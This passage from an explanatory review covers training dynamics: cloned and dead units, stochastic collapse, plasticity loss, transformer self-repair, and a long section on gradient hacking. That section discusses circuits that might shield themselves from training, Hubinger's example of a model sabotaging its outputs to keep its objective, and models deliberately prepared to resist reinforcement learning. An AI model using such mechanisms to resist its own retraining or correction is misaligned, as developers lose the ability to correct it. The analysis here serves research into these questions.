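Two units with matching incoming weights can still diverge if their outgoing weights differ. If the outgoing weights were 0.8 and 0.2, for example, the same step would change the incoming weights to 1.08 and 1.02.

Joudaki and colleagues also prove that clones can stay together when some of their weights differ, as long as certain sums are equal. Suppose A and B are clones in one layer, C and D are clones in the next, and these weights connect them:

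| | To C | To D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| From B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum | 4 | 4 | |

If A and B each output h, C and D each receive 4h. If C and D each have an error signal of δ, A and B each receive 4δ in the backward pass. The gradient on each of the four weights is hδ, so they all change by the same amount, which keeps the sums equal and leaves the four weights with only one degree of freedom.

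Joudaki and colleagues mention weight decay as an exception because it could break some of the symmetries. In this example, it wouldn't separate the clones if it shrank every weight by the same proportion. Shrinking the weights by 10% gives 2.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 2.7, and the sums still match.

### Experiments with cloned networks

Joudaki and colleagues tested the theorem on four kinds of image classifier: an MLP, a convolutional network, a residual network and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained each network for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Then they doubled its width by cloning its units, scaling the weights so that the activations stayed the same, and trained the larger network for 500 epochs.

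Under plain stochastic gradient descent, the cloned units did not diverge, so the extra units gave the network no new abilities. In tests with MLPs and vision transformers, Adam didn't separate them either. Adam's updates to two clones stay equal if its running averages for them start out equal.

Dropout, which switches off random units at each training step, separated clones because two clones get different gradients when only one is switched off. Adding random noise to the gradients also separated them. In MLPs, a single step with noise 0.01 times the size of the gradient was enough to start the separation. The vision transformers could also leave the region after a small disturbance, but they didn't move far from it.

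The two-unit example shows why such a small disturbance can be enough. If the incoming weights become 1.01 and 0.99 and the outgoing weights 0.51 and 0.49, the output rises from 1 to 1.0002. This is closer to the target of 2, so gradient descent widens the difference between the units. If the outgoing weights are swapped, the output falls to 0.9998 and gradient descent narrows the difference. The region is therefore a saddle, which training leaves after a disturbance in some directions and returns to after a disturbance in others. Random noise almost always pushes the weights at least slightly in a direction that leads away from it.

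Joudaki and colleagues suspect that many of these regions are unstable or saddle-like, but they didn't fully analyse the regions' stability. In the two-unit example, the difference between the clones grows at a rate proportional to the remaining error, so they separate very little once the network fits its data. Something similar could explain the vision transformers' behaviour, but the experiments don't show whether it does.

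### How gradient noise can pull units in

These clones were created deliberately, but Chen, Kunin and colleagues argue in *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) that ordinary training also produces them, because the noise from small random batches can pull weights towards invariant sets.

Besides clones, the paper studies vanished units, whose incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero. If the activation function gives zero for an input of zero, as ReLU and GELU do, gradient descent can't change such a unit. The gradients on its outgoing weights are zero because its output is zero, and those on its incoming weights are zero because no error signal passes back through outgoing weights of zero. A set of weight settings that gradient descent can't leave is called an invariant set. A hidden layer of 100 units has 100 of these for vanished units, one per unit, and 4,950 for clones, one per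 pair.

Batch noise doesn't separate exact clones, because every batch gives both clones the same gradient. Joudaki and colleagues instead added different noise to each weight. When units are only close to an invariant set, batch noise affects them less as they get closer, and this can draw them into the set.

Suppose a weight grows by 50% or shrinks by 40% at each step, with equal probability. On average it grows by 5% per step, but one step up and one step down together multiply it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 50 steps of each kind, only about 0.5% of the weight is left. A few runs with unusually many upward steps produce the high average, while the typical weight shrinks towards zero and the noise shrinks with it.

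For a single weight with an invariant set at zero, Chen and colleagues show that noise makes the set attractive if

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

L″(0) is the curvature of the loss at zero, and D measures the strength of the noise, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. With enough noise, the condition can hold even when L″(0) is negative, which makes zero a local maximum of the loss. In one example, the loss is ¼(θ² − 1)², which has minima at 1 and −1 and a maximum at 0. The noise has strength ζθ, and once ζ exceeds about 1.41, the weight θ collapses to zero. Simulations showed a sudden transition at the predicted point.

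In this case a structure lasts even though a path of decreasing loss leads away from zero, because the noise keeps training from following that path. Unlike a dead ReLU unit, the weight also tends to return after a small disturbance, so zero is an attractor. This is closer to self-maintenance than anything else about inactive units, because the weight's small size keeps the noise small, although the process keeps the unit from working.

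Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, with GELU in place of ReLU. After training, several layers contained large clusters of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates usually left fewer distinct neurons, as the theory predicts. Training for longer at a high learning rate also left fewer distinct neurons, even after the training loss had levelled off. This longer training improved accuracy on new images once the rate was lowered.

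Changing the batch size had more complicated effects than the theory predicts. The learning rate results support stochastic collapse in large networks, but they don't show that noise alone produced the clusters, which could also form because the task requires few distinct features. The mathematical conditions are stricter for neurons with residual connections.

### Loss of plasticity

If training gradually fills a network with dead and duplicate units, the network should get worse at learning new tasks. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, and it differs from forgetting because the network may still do well on old tasks.

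In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks. In each task, the network learned to distinguish two kinds of image, such as cats and houses. Accuracy on new images was up to 88% in early tasks, but by the 2,000th task the networks did about as well as a linear network or worse. In another experiment, a network learned 100 classes of image, five at a time, and the number of rarely active units rose rapidly. With all 100 classes, it was 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch.

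Dohare and colleagues prevented this loss with continual backpropagation, which occasionally gives the least useful units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. In a layer of 512 units, it reset about one unit every 200 steps. Inactive units nearly disappeared, and the network kept its ability to learn. This suggests that inactive units contribute to the loss, but a penalty on large weights also preserved plasticity in the two-class tasks without resetting any units.

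Joudaki and colleagues found a similar pattern over 40 image tasks. As accuracy fell, dead units became more common in MLPs, convolutional networks and residual networks, and duplicate units became more common in vision transformers. They argue that training leads networks into these states because it favours simple representations, which help on the current task but leave fewer distinct units for the next one. These results don't establish that the dead and duplicate units cause the decline in accuracy.

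The two studies disagree about some remedies. Normalisation, which rescales the activations in a layer, reduced dead and duplicate units in Joudaki and colleagues' experiments, but Dohare and colleagues found that it could worsen loss of plasticity. They found the same for dropout, even though dropout can separate clones. Releasing trapped units is therefore not always enough to restore learning.

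Language models also lose plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on eight languages in turn. At intervals they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese to see how quickly it learned. All the models eventually learned more slowly, though this happened later in the larger ones. The three smallest also slowed down when all eight languages were mixed throughout training, so plasticity loss doesn't require abrupt changes in the data. Abrupt changes may still increase the loss, since *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that it is smaller when tasks change gradually.

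Over 95% of the MLP units in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model became dormant, as did nearly 80% in one layer of the 106-million-parameter model. Yet in the 12-million-parameter model, which lost more plasticity than either, the share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle through the languages. Growth in the weights may also cause plasticity loss. *SingularClip* (2026) explains that when a network's output doesn't depend on the overall size of its weights, doubling them halves the gradient. Learning can then slow even if every unit is active.

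Counts of inactive units may include units that training can still change, because their definitions are looser than the theorem's. Joudaki and colleagues counted a unit as dead if it was silent on more than 95% of examples, so any remaining examples could still give it a gradient. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues counted a unit as dormant if its average activity was at most 1% of the layer's average. Their models used GELU, so these units weren't necessarily frozen. They also measured activity on Vietnamese text, so some of the units may have been active in the languages the models were trained on.

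The choice of examples can reverse the trend. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) found that the number of dead neurons fell in a task that gradually added image classes, partly because the growing test set was more likely to contain an image that activated a given neuron. Resetting dormant units doesn't always reduce their number. In *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026), a network trained with ReDo, which resets dormant units, ended with 62% of its units dormant, compared with 50% without ReDo.

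### What stays the same

Dead and cloned units are the clearest proven cases of structures that can persist whether or not the loss rewards them, but very little about them is guaranteed to persist. A dead unit keeps its incoming weights, apart from any weight decay, but contributes nothing on the training data. Cloned units can contribute, but they are only guaranteed to stay identical to each other. If two cloned curve detectors stopped being useful, training could weaken both at the same rate until neither detected curves.

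This protection is often fragile, since a little independent noise can separate clones and a change in earlier layers can revive a dead unit. These units persist because they are inert or redundant, not because they act to preserve a function. A working circuit could be inert in the same way only if changing its weights did not affect the training loss, for instance because the circuit was active only on inputs that never occur in training.

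## Whether a circuit could protect itself against training

A self-protecting circuit would have to persist while gradients were still changing its weights, unlike a dead unit, which persists because no gradient reaches it. The arguments for such circuits come mostly from thought experiments and toy models.

### Barriers that grow

In *Demons in Imperfect Search* (2020), johnswentworth, a writer on the forum LessWrong, explains the idea with a fable in which a ball rolling down a hilly surface represents gradient descent. A small bump separates the ball from a steep drop. Random jolts would normally carry the ball over the bump eventually, but the bump grows taller as the ball rolls, until the ball can no longer cross it. The path then narrows between high walls and becomes almost flat.

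The first bumps in the fable are accidental. Sometimes two of them push the ball in different directions, and the ball follows the stronger push. Over time, it ends up beside bumps that steer it strongly and keep it away from other bumps. In the fable, these bumps are called "demons". Demons require a search that uses only local information, and a feedback loop in which whatever steers the search now steers it more effectively later.

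The post gives examples from chemistry, business and genetics. Early in the history of life, some chemicals changed the energy barriers between reactions in ways that produced more of themselves. Managers in a company may choose actions that make them look good, and some of these, such as changing how the company evaluates managers, weaken the link between looking good and making a profit.

Genes are the clearest example. Normally, each of a parent's two versions of a gene has an equal chance of reaching a child. A meiotic driver is a gene that raises its own chance. In some mice, a driver on the male sex chromosome makes its carriers father only sons, all of whom inherit it. If 10% of males carry it and all males have the same number of offspring, 18% carry it in the next generation and 64% after four generations, even though females become rarer. Presgraves (2026) concludes that meiotic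 drive is more common than biologists used to think. *Genes did misalignment first* (2025) compares meiotic drive to a model that influences its own training.

The comparison is limited, however, because a driver spreads by leaving more copies than its rivals. Gradient descent adjusts a single set of weights, so a circuit can't take over a network that way.

In the comments on the fable, Richard Ngo objected that a self-reinforcing feedback loop is not the same as an optimiser. He thought an explanation of demons should focus on them deliberately choosing to reinforce themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo asked how demons differ from ordinary local minima. He also cited EURISKO, a program that developed its own problem-solving rules. One rule inserted its own name as the creator of other useful rules, which made the program use it more often. Kokotajlo doubted that anything more sophisticated would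 have followed if the program had kept running.

johnswentworth replied that demons come from competition between barriers, while a local minimum can trap a search without any competition. This competition requires a landscape in which a bump that steers the ball now will probably continue to do so. On a surface of unrelated random bumps, an early winner would have no lasting advantage. The reply left open which measurable properties a landscape needs.

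Ngo's distinction matters for gradient hacking, which is deliberate by definition. But a circuit could protect itself without intentions if a feedback loop kept preserving it even when removing it would lower the loss.

### A landscape of repeating hills

A small computer model turns the fable into a function that gradient descent can minimise:

L(x) = −x₀ + ε × (x₁S₁(x) + x₂S₂(x) + … + x₁₆S₁₆(x))

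The vector x has one main coordinate, x₀, and 16 side coordinates. The term −x₀ makes the loss fall as x₀ rises. Each S is a pattern of hills and valleys made of five random waves, and it repeats every 2π in every direction. All the coordinates start at zero, so the hills have no height at first. The height of pattern 7, for example, is proportional to x₇, so moving x₇ away from zero makes its hills taller. If their slopes also tend to push x₇ further from zero, the pattern strengthens itself.

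The published run had ε = 0.0025 and lasted 5,000 steps. Each step combined a move of fixed length down the gradient with random noise of about the same typical length. The run had three phases:

- Until about step 2,500, x₀ rose steadily while the side coordinates wandered.
- Between about steps 2,500 and 4,000, a combination of patterns strengthened itself rapidly and pushed the side coordinates outwards, though this slowed after step 3,500.
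- From about step 4,000, the search was stuck in a local valley and x₀ made no further progress.

The hills can stop x₀ only if their uphill slope cancels the constant downhill slope of 1. To do this, the side coordinates, each multiplied by the slope of its pattern, must add up to 1/0.0025, or 400. If all 16 patterns had a slope of 2, the side coordinates would have to average 12.5. Because each step has a fixed length, a steep sideways slope also slows x₀ before it stops. When the sideways slope is ten times as steep as the slope along x₀, only about a tenth of each step is along x₀.

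The model is contrived, as its creator conceded. The formula itself makes each pattern grow along its own coordinate, and nothing in the model shows that real networks have a similar link.

It is also unclear whether any selection takes place. Another programmer reproduced the trapping with a single side coordinate and ε = 0.1, which leaves only one pattern and so nothing to select from. The model's creator then tried other random seeds, found one that didn't show the effect, and took this as a sign that selection still mattered. The programmer replied that this case was special because its ridges lay exactly at right angles to x₀, and that progress slowed sharply after about 15,000 steps if the run continued. A simpler explanation is that the search gets caught on the first suitable ridge.

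A single run with 16 patterns can't show whether selection matters. If it does, the patterns that trap the search should tend, across many runs, to be the most self-reinforcing ones, not just the first ones the search reaches.

Even if selection occurs, the trapped search doesn't meet the definition of self-protection. The loss would be lower far along x₀, but every path there from the valley starts uphill, as any path out of a local minimum does.

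### Penalties for change

In ordinary supervised training the loss landscape doesn't change, unlike in the fable, where the bumps grow. *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* (2021) explains that once the training data is fixed, the loss is a fixed function of all the weights, and a model is one point on that landscape. A circuit seems to reshape the landscape only if we hold its own weights constant and look at the loss as a function of the others, but training changes the circuit's weights too.

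The post divides possible gradient hackers into three kinds. A *convergent* one sits at a local minimum of the loss that happens to suit its objective. A *nonconvergent* one exploits a flaw in the optimiser to stay away from a minimum. A *nonstationary* one changes the training data and therefore the loss. The post suggests that bad local minima are probably rare in large networks, but gives no rigorous argument for this.

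Hubinger introduced the term in *Gradient hacking* (2019). In his example, a model checks whether its objective has changed and performs extremely badly if it has, which is supposed to stop gradient descent from changing the objective. *Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work* (2022) explains why this fails and reports that Hubinger no longer endorses the example. Gradient descent chooses each change using the slope of the loss at the current weights, without first testing the result. If slightly increasing a weight raises the loss at a steady rate, slightly decreasing it lowers the loss, so the slope can't oppose movement in both directions. If the loss is flat near the current weights but rises steeply a short distance away, the gradient doesn't reflect that rise.

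A smooth penalty could still pull a weight back after it has moved. Suppose the loss falls by 0.1 for each unit increase in a weight θ, and a protective circuit adds a penalty of ½h(θ − c)², where c is the value the circuit protects and h = 10 is the strength of the penalty. If c and h were constant, θ would stop only 0.01 above c, where the two slopes cancel.

But the network also stores c in its weights. Moving c towards θ reduces the penalty, so training raises both. They soon rise together at 0.05 per unit of time (1/η steps), half the speed at which θ would rise without the penalty.

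If another useful circuit held c in place, θ would stay close to it for much longer. Training could still lower the loss by reducing h, but the slope of the loss with respect to h is ½(θ − c)², or 0.00005. At a learning rate of 0.01, removing the penalty this way would take about 6.7 million steps. Weight decay with a coefficient of 0.1 would be much faster, removing 99% of h in about 4,600 steps.

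The formula also shows why such a penalty is unlikely to develop. Its slope with respect to h is never negative, so gradient descent never strengthens the penalty. A protective circuit might therefore last a long time once it existed, but it would have to develop for some other reason.

### Attempts to build one by hand

*Obstacles to gradient hacking* describes an attempt to build a working example of a circuit that protects itself against training. The design had an "honest" subnetwork that did the training task, a second subnetwork with a different objective, and a mechanism that made the honest subnetwork's output worse unless the second subnetwork did well on its own objective. Gradient descent would then improve the second subnetwork, which would reduce the damage. But it would also make that subnetwork's objective easier and disable the mechanism. Nobody involved found a way to prevent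 this in a reasonably ordinary network.

Multiplying the hidden objective's output by zero would block its gradients but would also stop the objective from affecting anything. A staircase-shaped function could pass on a value while blocking gradients, because each step has zero slope, but the network would have to learn that function and keep it intact. Another component could hold the objective in place if it depended on exactly the same weights, though much of the protection would then come from the ordinary loss.

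One commenter suggested that a circuit could protect itself through redundancy. If two circuits can each produce the same result, changing either one alone makes no difference, so the gradients for both should be close to zero. The post's author replied with a short proof that if both gradients were always zero, the circuits couldn't affect the result while they agree. Suppose a smooth function C combines the two circuits' outputs, and both outputs equal x. The rate of change of C(x, x) is the sum of C's slopes for the two inputs. If both slopes are zero for every x, C(x, x) never changes.

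The commenter replied that the idea didn't require a separate part of the network to combine the circuits. The proof still shows that two matching circuits can't control a smooth output together while avoiding all gradients, but it doesn't rule out every kind of redundancy.

In *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples* (2022), Ngo doubts that a model can create new local minima, but thinks it might steer training for a while. At a saddle point, for instance, a small difference in the model's output could affect which way training goes. Gradient descent would eventually change the weights behind this behaviour, but if the behaviour came from general reasoning that many weights support, the weights the model was targeting might change first. Ngo calls his examples preliminary. He also worries that gradient hacking may not be a very useful category, because many ordinary ways of pursuing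 a goal would count as gradient hacking.

### Why gradient descent is hard to resist

A broader argument against self-protection relies on five properties of gradient descent: it updates all connected weights at once, moves in the steepest direction, has no memory, uses only first-order effects, and measures those effects for infinitesimal changes.

Suppose circuit H makes component X produce a wrong output. Gradient descent simultaneously weakens H's internal calculations, disrupts its inputs, weakens its connection to X, makes X less sensitive to H, and reduces X's effect on the output. For example, suppose a harmful signal passes through three weights of 1 and adds an error of 1 to the output. If the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.1, one step lowers each weight to 0.9 and the error to 0.9³, or 0.729.

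Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), momentum and Adam all update every weight that receives a gradient, except in frozen units and where the programmer has blocked gradients. But in the example, each weight's gradient depends on the other two weights, so if one weight is close to zero, the other two change very slowly.

Gradient descent follows the steepest direction, which leaves less room for harmful parts than a search that accepts any improvement. A genetic algorithm can keep a selfish part if the rest of the solution improves enough to compensate. This may be why biological examples such as meiotic drive make self-protection seem more plausible than it is under gradient descent.

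Real optimisers don't always take the steepest direction for the full training data. SGD follows the steepest direction for the current minibatch, the small group of examples used in that step. Momentum mixes in earlier gradients. Adam rescales updates, so small gradients give a circuit less protection from training.

Because plain gradient descent has no memory, it doesn't protect a circuit that raises the loss now, even if the circuit lowered the loss before or would lower it later. Momentum and Adam do store information about past gradients, but not about past performance. Suppose a weight under Adam usually has a gradient of 0.01 and then receives a single gradient of 10. With common settings, the spike moves the weight about as far as 32 normal steps would. It also raises Adam's average of squared gradients so much that the usual gradient then moves the weight at about 3% of the normal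 speed. The slowdown takes thousands of steps to wear off.

A brief gradient spike can therefore make a weight respond less to weak gradients for a while, but the spike first moves the weight a long way. Gradient clipping reduces this effect by limiting the size of the spike. If clipping cuts the spike from 10 to 1, the weight afterwards responds at about 30% of its normal speed.

Gradient descent uses only first-order effects, so a circuit can't prevent a change by making it cause damage later. If changing a circuit triggers a large error, training makes the change anyway, and later updates then act to reduce the error. The same is true of momentum and Adam, which use gradients but don't calculate the later effects of an update.

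But real steps have a finite size, so they can jump over narrow barriers. Their size also limits how strong a protective penalty can be. In the earlier example, with c constant and a learning rate of 0.1, any h above 20 would make plain gradient descent push θ further away at each step instead of holding it in place.

### Where the argument has gaps

The argument's supporters accept that it has exceptions in practice. Clipping could protect very large weights by limiting how far they move. If a weight of 100 can move by at most 0.001 per step, gradient updates would take at least 100,000 steps to bring it to zero. But with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay coefficient of 0.1, weight decay at first shrinks it by 0.01 per step, ten times the most that a gradient update can.

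A circuit might also raise the loss on some examples and lower it on others, so that the gradients on its weights cancel within a minibatch. This would be hard to sustain because each minibatch contains different examples. If the gradients cancelled across the whole training set, the circuit would be at a flat point of the ordinary loss, where a small change to its weights would not lower the average loss to first order.

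Finally, a circuit could last in a region where the loss falls very slowly, or behind an operation that blocks gradients. Optimisers that account for curvature would cross many slow regions faster. But *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* notes that developers often stop training large models before they converge. A circuit may therefore only need to last until the run ends, and the five properties don't guarantee that gradient descent will remove it by then.

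TAR (tampering attack resistance) is a training method that adjusts a model's weights to keep later fine-tuning from removing the model's safety behaviour. Several hundred steps of fine-tuning can still consistently undo this protection. A circuit has much less control over the weights than the people who train the network, so this is evidence that a circuit couldn't strongly protect itself against training. It isn't proof, because a better method might succeed.

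### Making SGD store information

Under special conditions, a network can determine how SGD changes one of its weights. In 2023, researchers used this to build a state machine, a system (such as a counter) that stores a state and updates it by a rule. An SGD step normally makes a network more accurate, but here it also writes the next state into a weight.

In its simplest form, the network's output is

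output = s + [ŷ − n]

The weight s stores the current state, n is the new state, and ŷ is the network's prediction of the right answer. Backpropagation treats the part in brackets as constant. If ŷ is correct, the output is wrong by s − n. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 1, one step of SGD changes s to n.

Suppose the counter is at 3 and should move to 4, and the right answer is 10. The output is 3 + 10 − 4 = 9, which is 1 too low. SGD raises s by 1 to correct the error, so the counter is now at 4.

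This works only under restrictive conditions. One is that something has to block the gradients inside the brackets. Otherwise, training would also adjust the calculations of ŷ and n to remove the error, and the network would lose its control over s. Some experiments used a built-in software function to block the gradients, and another used a staircase of sigmoid functions. Ordinary ReLU networks are less suitable because training can change the slopes that would have to block the gradients.

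The network also has to predict the right answers almost perfectly. If ŷ is 0.3 too high in the example, s ends up at 3.7 instead of 4. The researchers tested this with a network that classified points by their distance from the origin and counted how many had a first coordinate above 3. One version had the exact solution built in, while the other had learned it from 500,000 examples. Small errors in the learned version made the count inaccurate.

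Storing information usually makes the network's output less accurate as well. At a learning rate of 0.01, the output has to be wrong by 100 to change the weight s by 1. The network can reduce this error to 1 by storing each count as 0.01, but that makes the weight more sensitive to prediction errors.

With minibatches, the weight can store a total or a proportion, but not a state that depends on the order of examples within a batch, because the network processes each example separately and SGD averages the results. Another experiment used a set of handwritten digits in which some images were flipped. One network recognised the digits with 94% accuracy, and another detected flipped images with 99% accuracy. Together, the two networks made a weight track the proportion of flipped images.

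The method doesn't work with momentum or Adam, because the next update then depends on the optimiser's running averages, which are not part of the network's input. The researchers thought this problem was probably impossible to overcome, but did not rule out a solution. They also built the state machine in a non-standard architecture rather than an ordinary MLP or transformer.

The construction proves that SGD can carry information determined by the network's computation from one training step to the next. It doesn't show that training would produce such a mechanism, since people designed it and each update normally requires an error that raises the loss. A counter also doesn't protect itself, since for that the stored information would have to help preserve the circuit that writes it.

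### When outputs become training data

The argument from the five properties applies to supervised learning on a fixed dataset, where the model's answers don't affect which examples it sees next. In reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, a model tries out responses and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned high rewards. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploration Hacking* that in on-policy RL, the current version of the model generates its own training data.

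Suppose a model must choose between two answers, A and B. B is right, but the model chooses it with a probability p of only 0.1%. A single weight, equal to the logit of B minus the logit of A, determines p. In supervised learning, the data supplies the right answer, and the gradient pushes the weight towards B with a strength of 1 − p, or 0.999. In RL with a reward of 1 for B and 0 for A, the model gets a signal only when it chooses B, so the average push is p(1 − p), or about 0.001. Raising p to 50% takes about 8 units of time in supervised learning and about 1,013 in RL.

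A circuit that makes B rare therefore also weakens the training signal that would remove the circuit. This comes closer to self-protection than anything in the supervised examples, because the circuit's activity keeps the corrective data from appearing, though this doesn't require a deliberate plan. The protection is partial, since reward still increases steadily as B becomes more likely. Training methods that encourage varied responses can make B appear sooner.

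Jang and colleagues found that language models can resist reinforcement learning when researchers have deliberately prepared them to do so.

Even without RL, a model's outputs can enter later training data. *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* describes a hypothetical model that writes jokes people repost online. If developers later train the model on those jokes, it may produce more of them. Usually, though, developers train a newer model on the data, so the original model's outputs don't affect its own weights. The feedback is also slow, and people choose what to share, so a model would have little control over the result.

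*Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?* (2026), which largely develops ideas by a writer called Janus, offers a more specific hypothesis. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic language model, often explains that it is acting out of concern for others. Because a language model generates each token based on the text so far, such an explanation can make the rest of the response more caring too. If training rewards the whole response, the model becomes more likely to produce both the explanation and the behaviour that follows, which could create a feedback loop.

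The post concludes that this was probably not deliberate under normal training conditions. It also acknowledges that the reward system may have favoured virtuous-sounding explanations. In that case, the behaviour would persist because training rewarded it, much as the loss supports a useful circuit. The post reports no training experiment that distinguishes between these possibilities.

Its appendix suggests why RL might strengthen the circuits that produced a response and not others that could have produced the same words. Inactive ReLU neurons receive no gradient, so a reward mainly changes the circuits that were active. But a penalty would also mainly change the active circuits, so being active only makes a circuit easier to change, and the reward alone determines whether the change strengthens or weakens it.

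## Self-repair and stable activity during inference

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small shows self-repair. When Wang and colleagues ablated its regular name mover heads, later components made up for most of the loss within the same forward pass. The ablated heads stay off, whereas a block in Conway's Game of Life regrows a missing cell.

### Measuring the repair

A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of a token. The residual stream is a sum, so researchers can calculate this effect from an ordinary run by applying the final step that turns the stream into logits to the component's output. A component can also affect the answer indirectly, through later components that use its output.

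If nothing else responded to an ablation, the logit would change by exactly the component's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore define

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the component's direct effect)

In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model makes up for 60% of the head's lost contribution.

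### How much comes back

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this response in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model from Google DeepMind. They gave it 1,209 prompts that test factual recall, such as which sport an athlete plays. They replaced the attention output of one layer at a time with outputs from other prompts. In one example, replacing the attention output of layer 18 made the attention heads in layer 20 contribute much more to the most likely token.

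Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also responded to an ablation by lowering it less. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was also nearly proportional to the direct effect, and for layer 23 a linear fit between them explained 92% of the variation.

Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads instead of whole layers, using ordinary text, and found self-repair in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, mostly for heads in later layers. The repair was usually incomplete, and its size varied widely between tokens. For the same head, it could be negligible on one token and exceed the head's original effect on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction.

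### Rescaling, erasure and backup heads

Some of this repair needs no response from any head or neuron. Before a transformer calculates its logits, a normalisation step divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head often makes the stream slightly smaller, so S falls to S′ and everything that remains is scaled up:

new logit = (S/S′) × (old logit − direct effect)

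If the old logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the new logit is 1.02 × (15 − 0.5) = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimated that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

Erasure is another source of repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. If someone ablates the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, the most important neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But which neurons matter most varies with the text. For one head in Pythia-160m, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens.

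The third source of self-repair is backup heads, which look more purpose-built for it than the other sources. Rushing and Nanda doubt that they are, because the backup name movers in GPT-2 small also copy names in ordinary text. These heads also start copying names on IOI sentences if they receive the residual stream that the regular name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many components work iteratively, each reading the model's current prediction and reducing the remaining error. A later head would then reduce whatever error earlier components left, whether or not any of them had been ablated.

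One attention head in GPT-2 Medium contributed less when three times its own output was added to its input. This fits the idea that a head contributes less when its job already seems to be done. The idea doesn't cover every head, since previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to benefit from self-repair.

### Opposition in the intact model

An ablation compares a model only with and without a component, so it can't show whether a backup switches on abruptly or responds in proportion to how much of the component is lost. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied that amount gradually. They asked Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

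Every true statement had a false partner that differed in a single detail. The researchers set the core neurons to various points between their activations on the two statements, and called the position on this scale the dose, λ. At λ = 1 the activation is normal, at λ = 0 it is halfway and favours neither verdict, and at λ = −1 it is the partner's. For most of the later units they studied, the contribution to the right verdict followed a straight line:

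E(λ) = own + γλ

With made-up values of own = 0.1 and γ = −0.5, the unit contributes −0.4 in the intact model, 0.1 at the halfway point and 0.6 at full reversal. It pushes against the core neurons throughout, even as its contribution shifts from opposing the right verdict to supporting it. If the unit were instead a backup that switched on only after a large loss, its contribution would stay flat at first and then rise.

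Of 81 units that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same linear relationship, all with negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of opposition that was already present.

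This is a good explanation for units that clearly oppose the answer in the intact model, as the leading examples did. But a negative slope alone doesn't prove that a unit opposed the answer there. With own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5, a unit would contribute nothing in the intact model and 0.5 at the halfway point, as one would expect of a backup. The researchers also chose the units because their output weights favour or suppress words related to truth, so the proportions may not hold for other units.

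*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja et al., 2026) divided the repair on IOI sentences by source. It separated copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a name the model is about to predict, from all other heads and MLP blocks. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small are copy-suppression heads. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten heads that most favoured the right name led to 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.32 came from copy-suppression heads suppressing less, 0.51 from other components, and 0.14 from rescaling. The 0.51 may include components that simply opposed the right name less, so the result doesn't show how much of the repair is true backup.

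Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to rescaling in the cases they checked, less than Rushing and Nanda estimated. The disagreement is probably partly because Rushing and Nanda measured one token's logit, whereas the 2026 studies measured the difference between the logits of competing answers. Increasing all logits by 2% adds 0.3 to a logit of 15, but only 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.5.

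Gupta and colleagues also found that larger models repaired themselves less. They ablated heads in Pythia models until the direct loss was about 0.8 logits. Then they repeated the ablation while holding other heads at their normal outputs, to prevent those heads from responding:

| Fall in the logit difference | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct loss from the ablated heads | 0.80 | 0.85 |
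| All other components free to respond | −0.07 | 0.58 |
| Main backup heads held | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Backup and copy-suppression heads held | 0.73 | 1.02 |

The smaller model more than made up for the loss, while the larger one recovered about a third of it. One reason is that copy suppression normally lowers the logit difference by 1.1 in the smaller model but only 0.2 in the larger one, so the larger model has little suppression to release. Backup heads still helped in the larger model, since holding them fixed added 0.30 to the damage, but the responses of other heads may have cancelled much of their benefit.

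Damage to weights can trigger the same response. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, using a deliberately poor method. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. The weights stayed damaged, so the model has to compensate again in every forward pass.

### A learned function or a side effect

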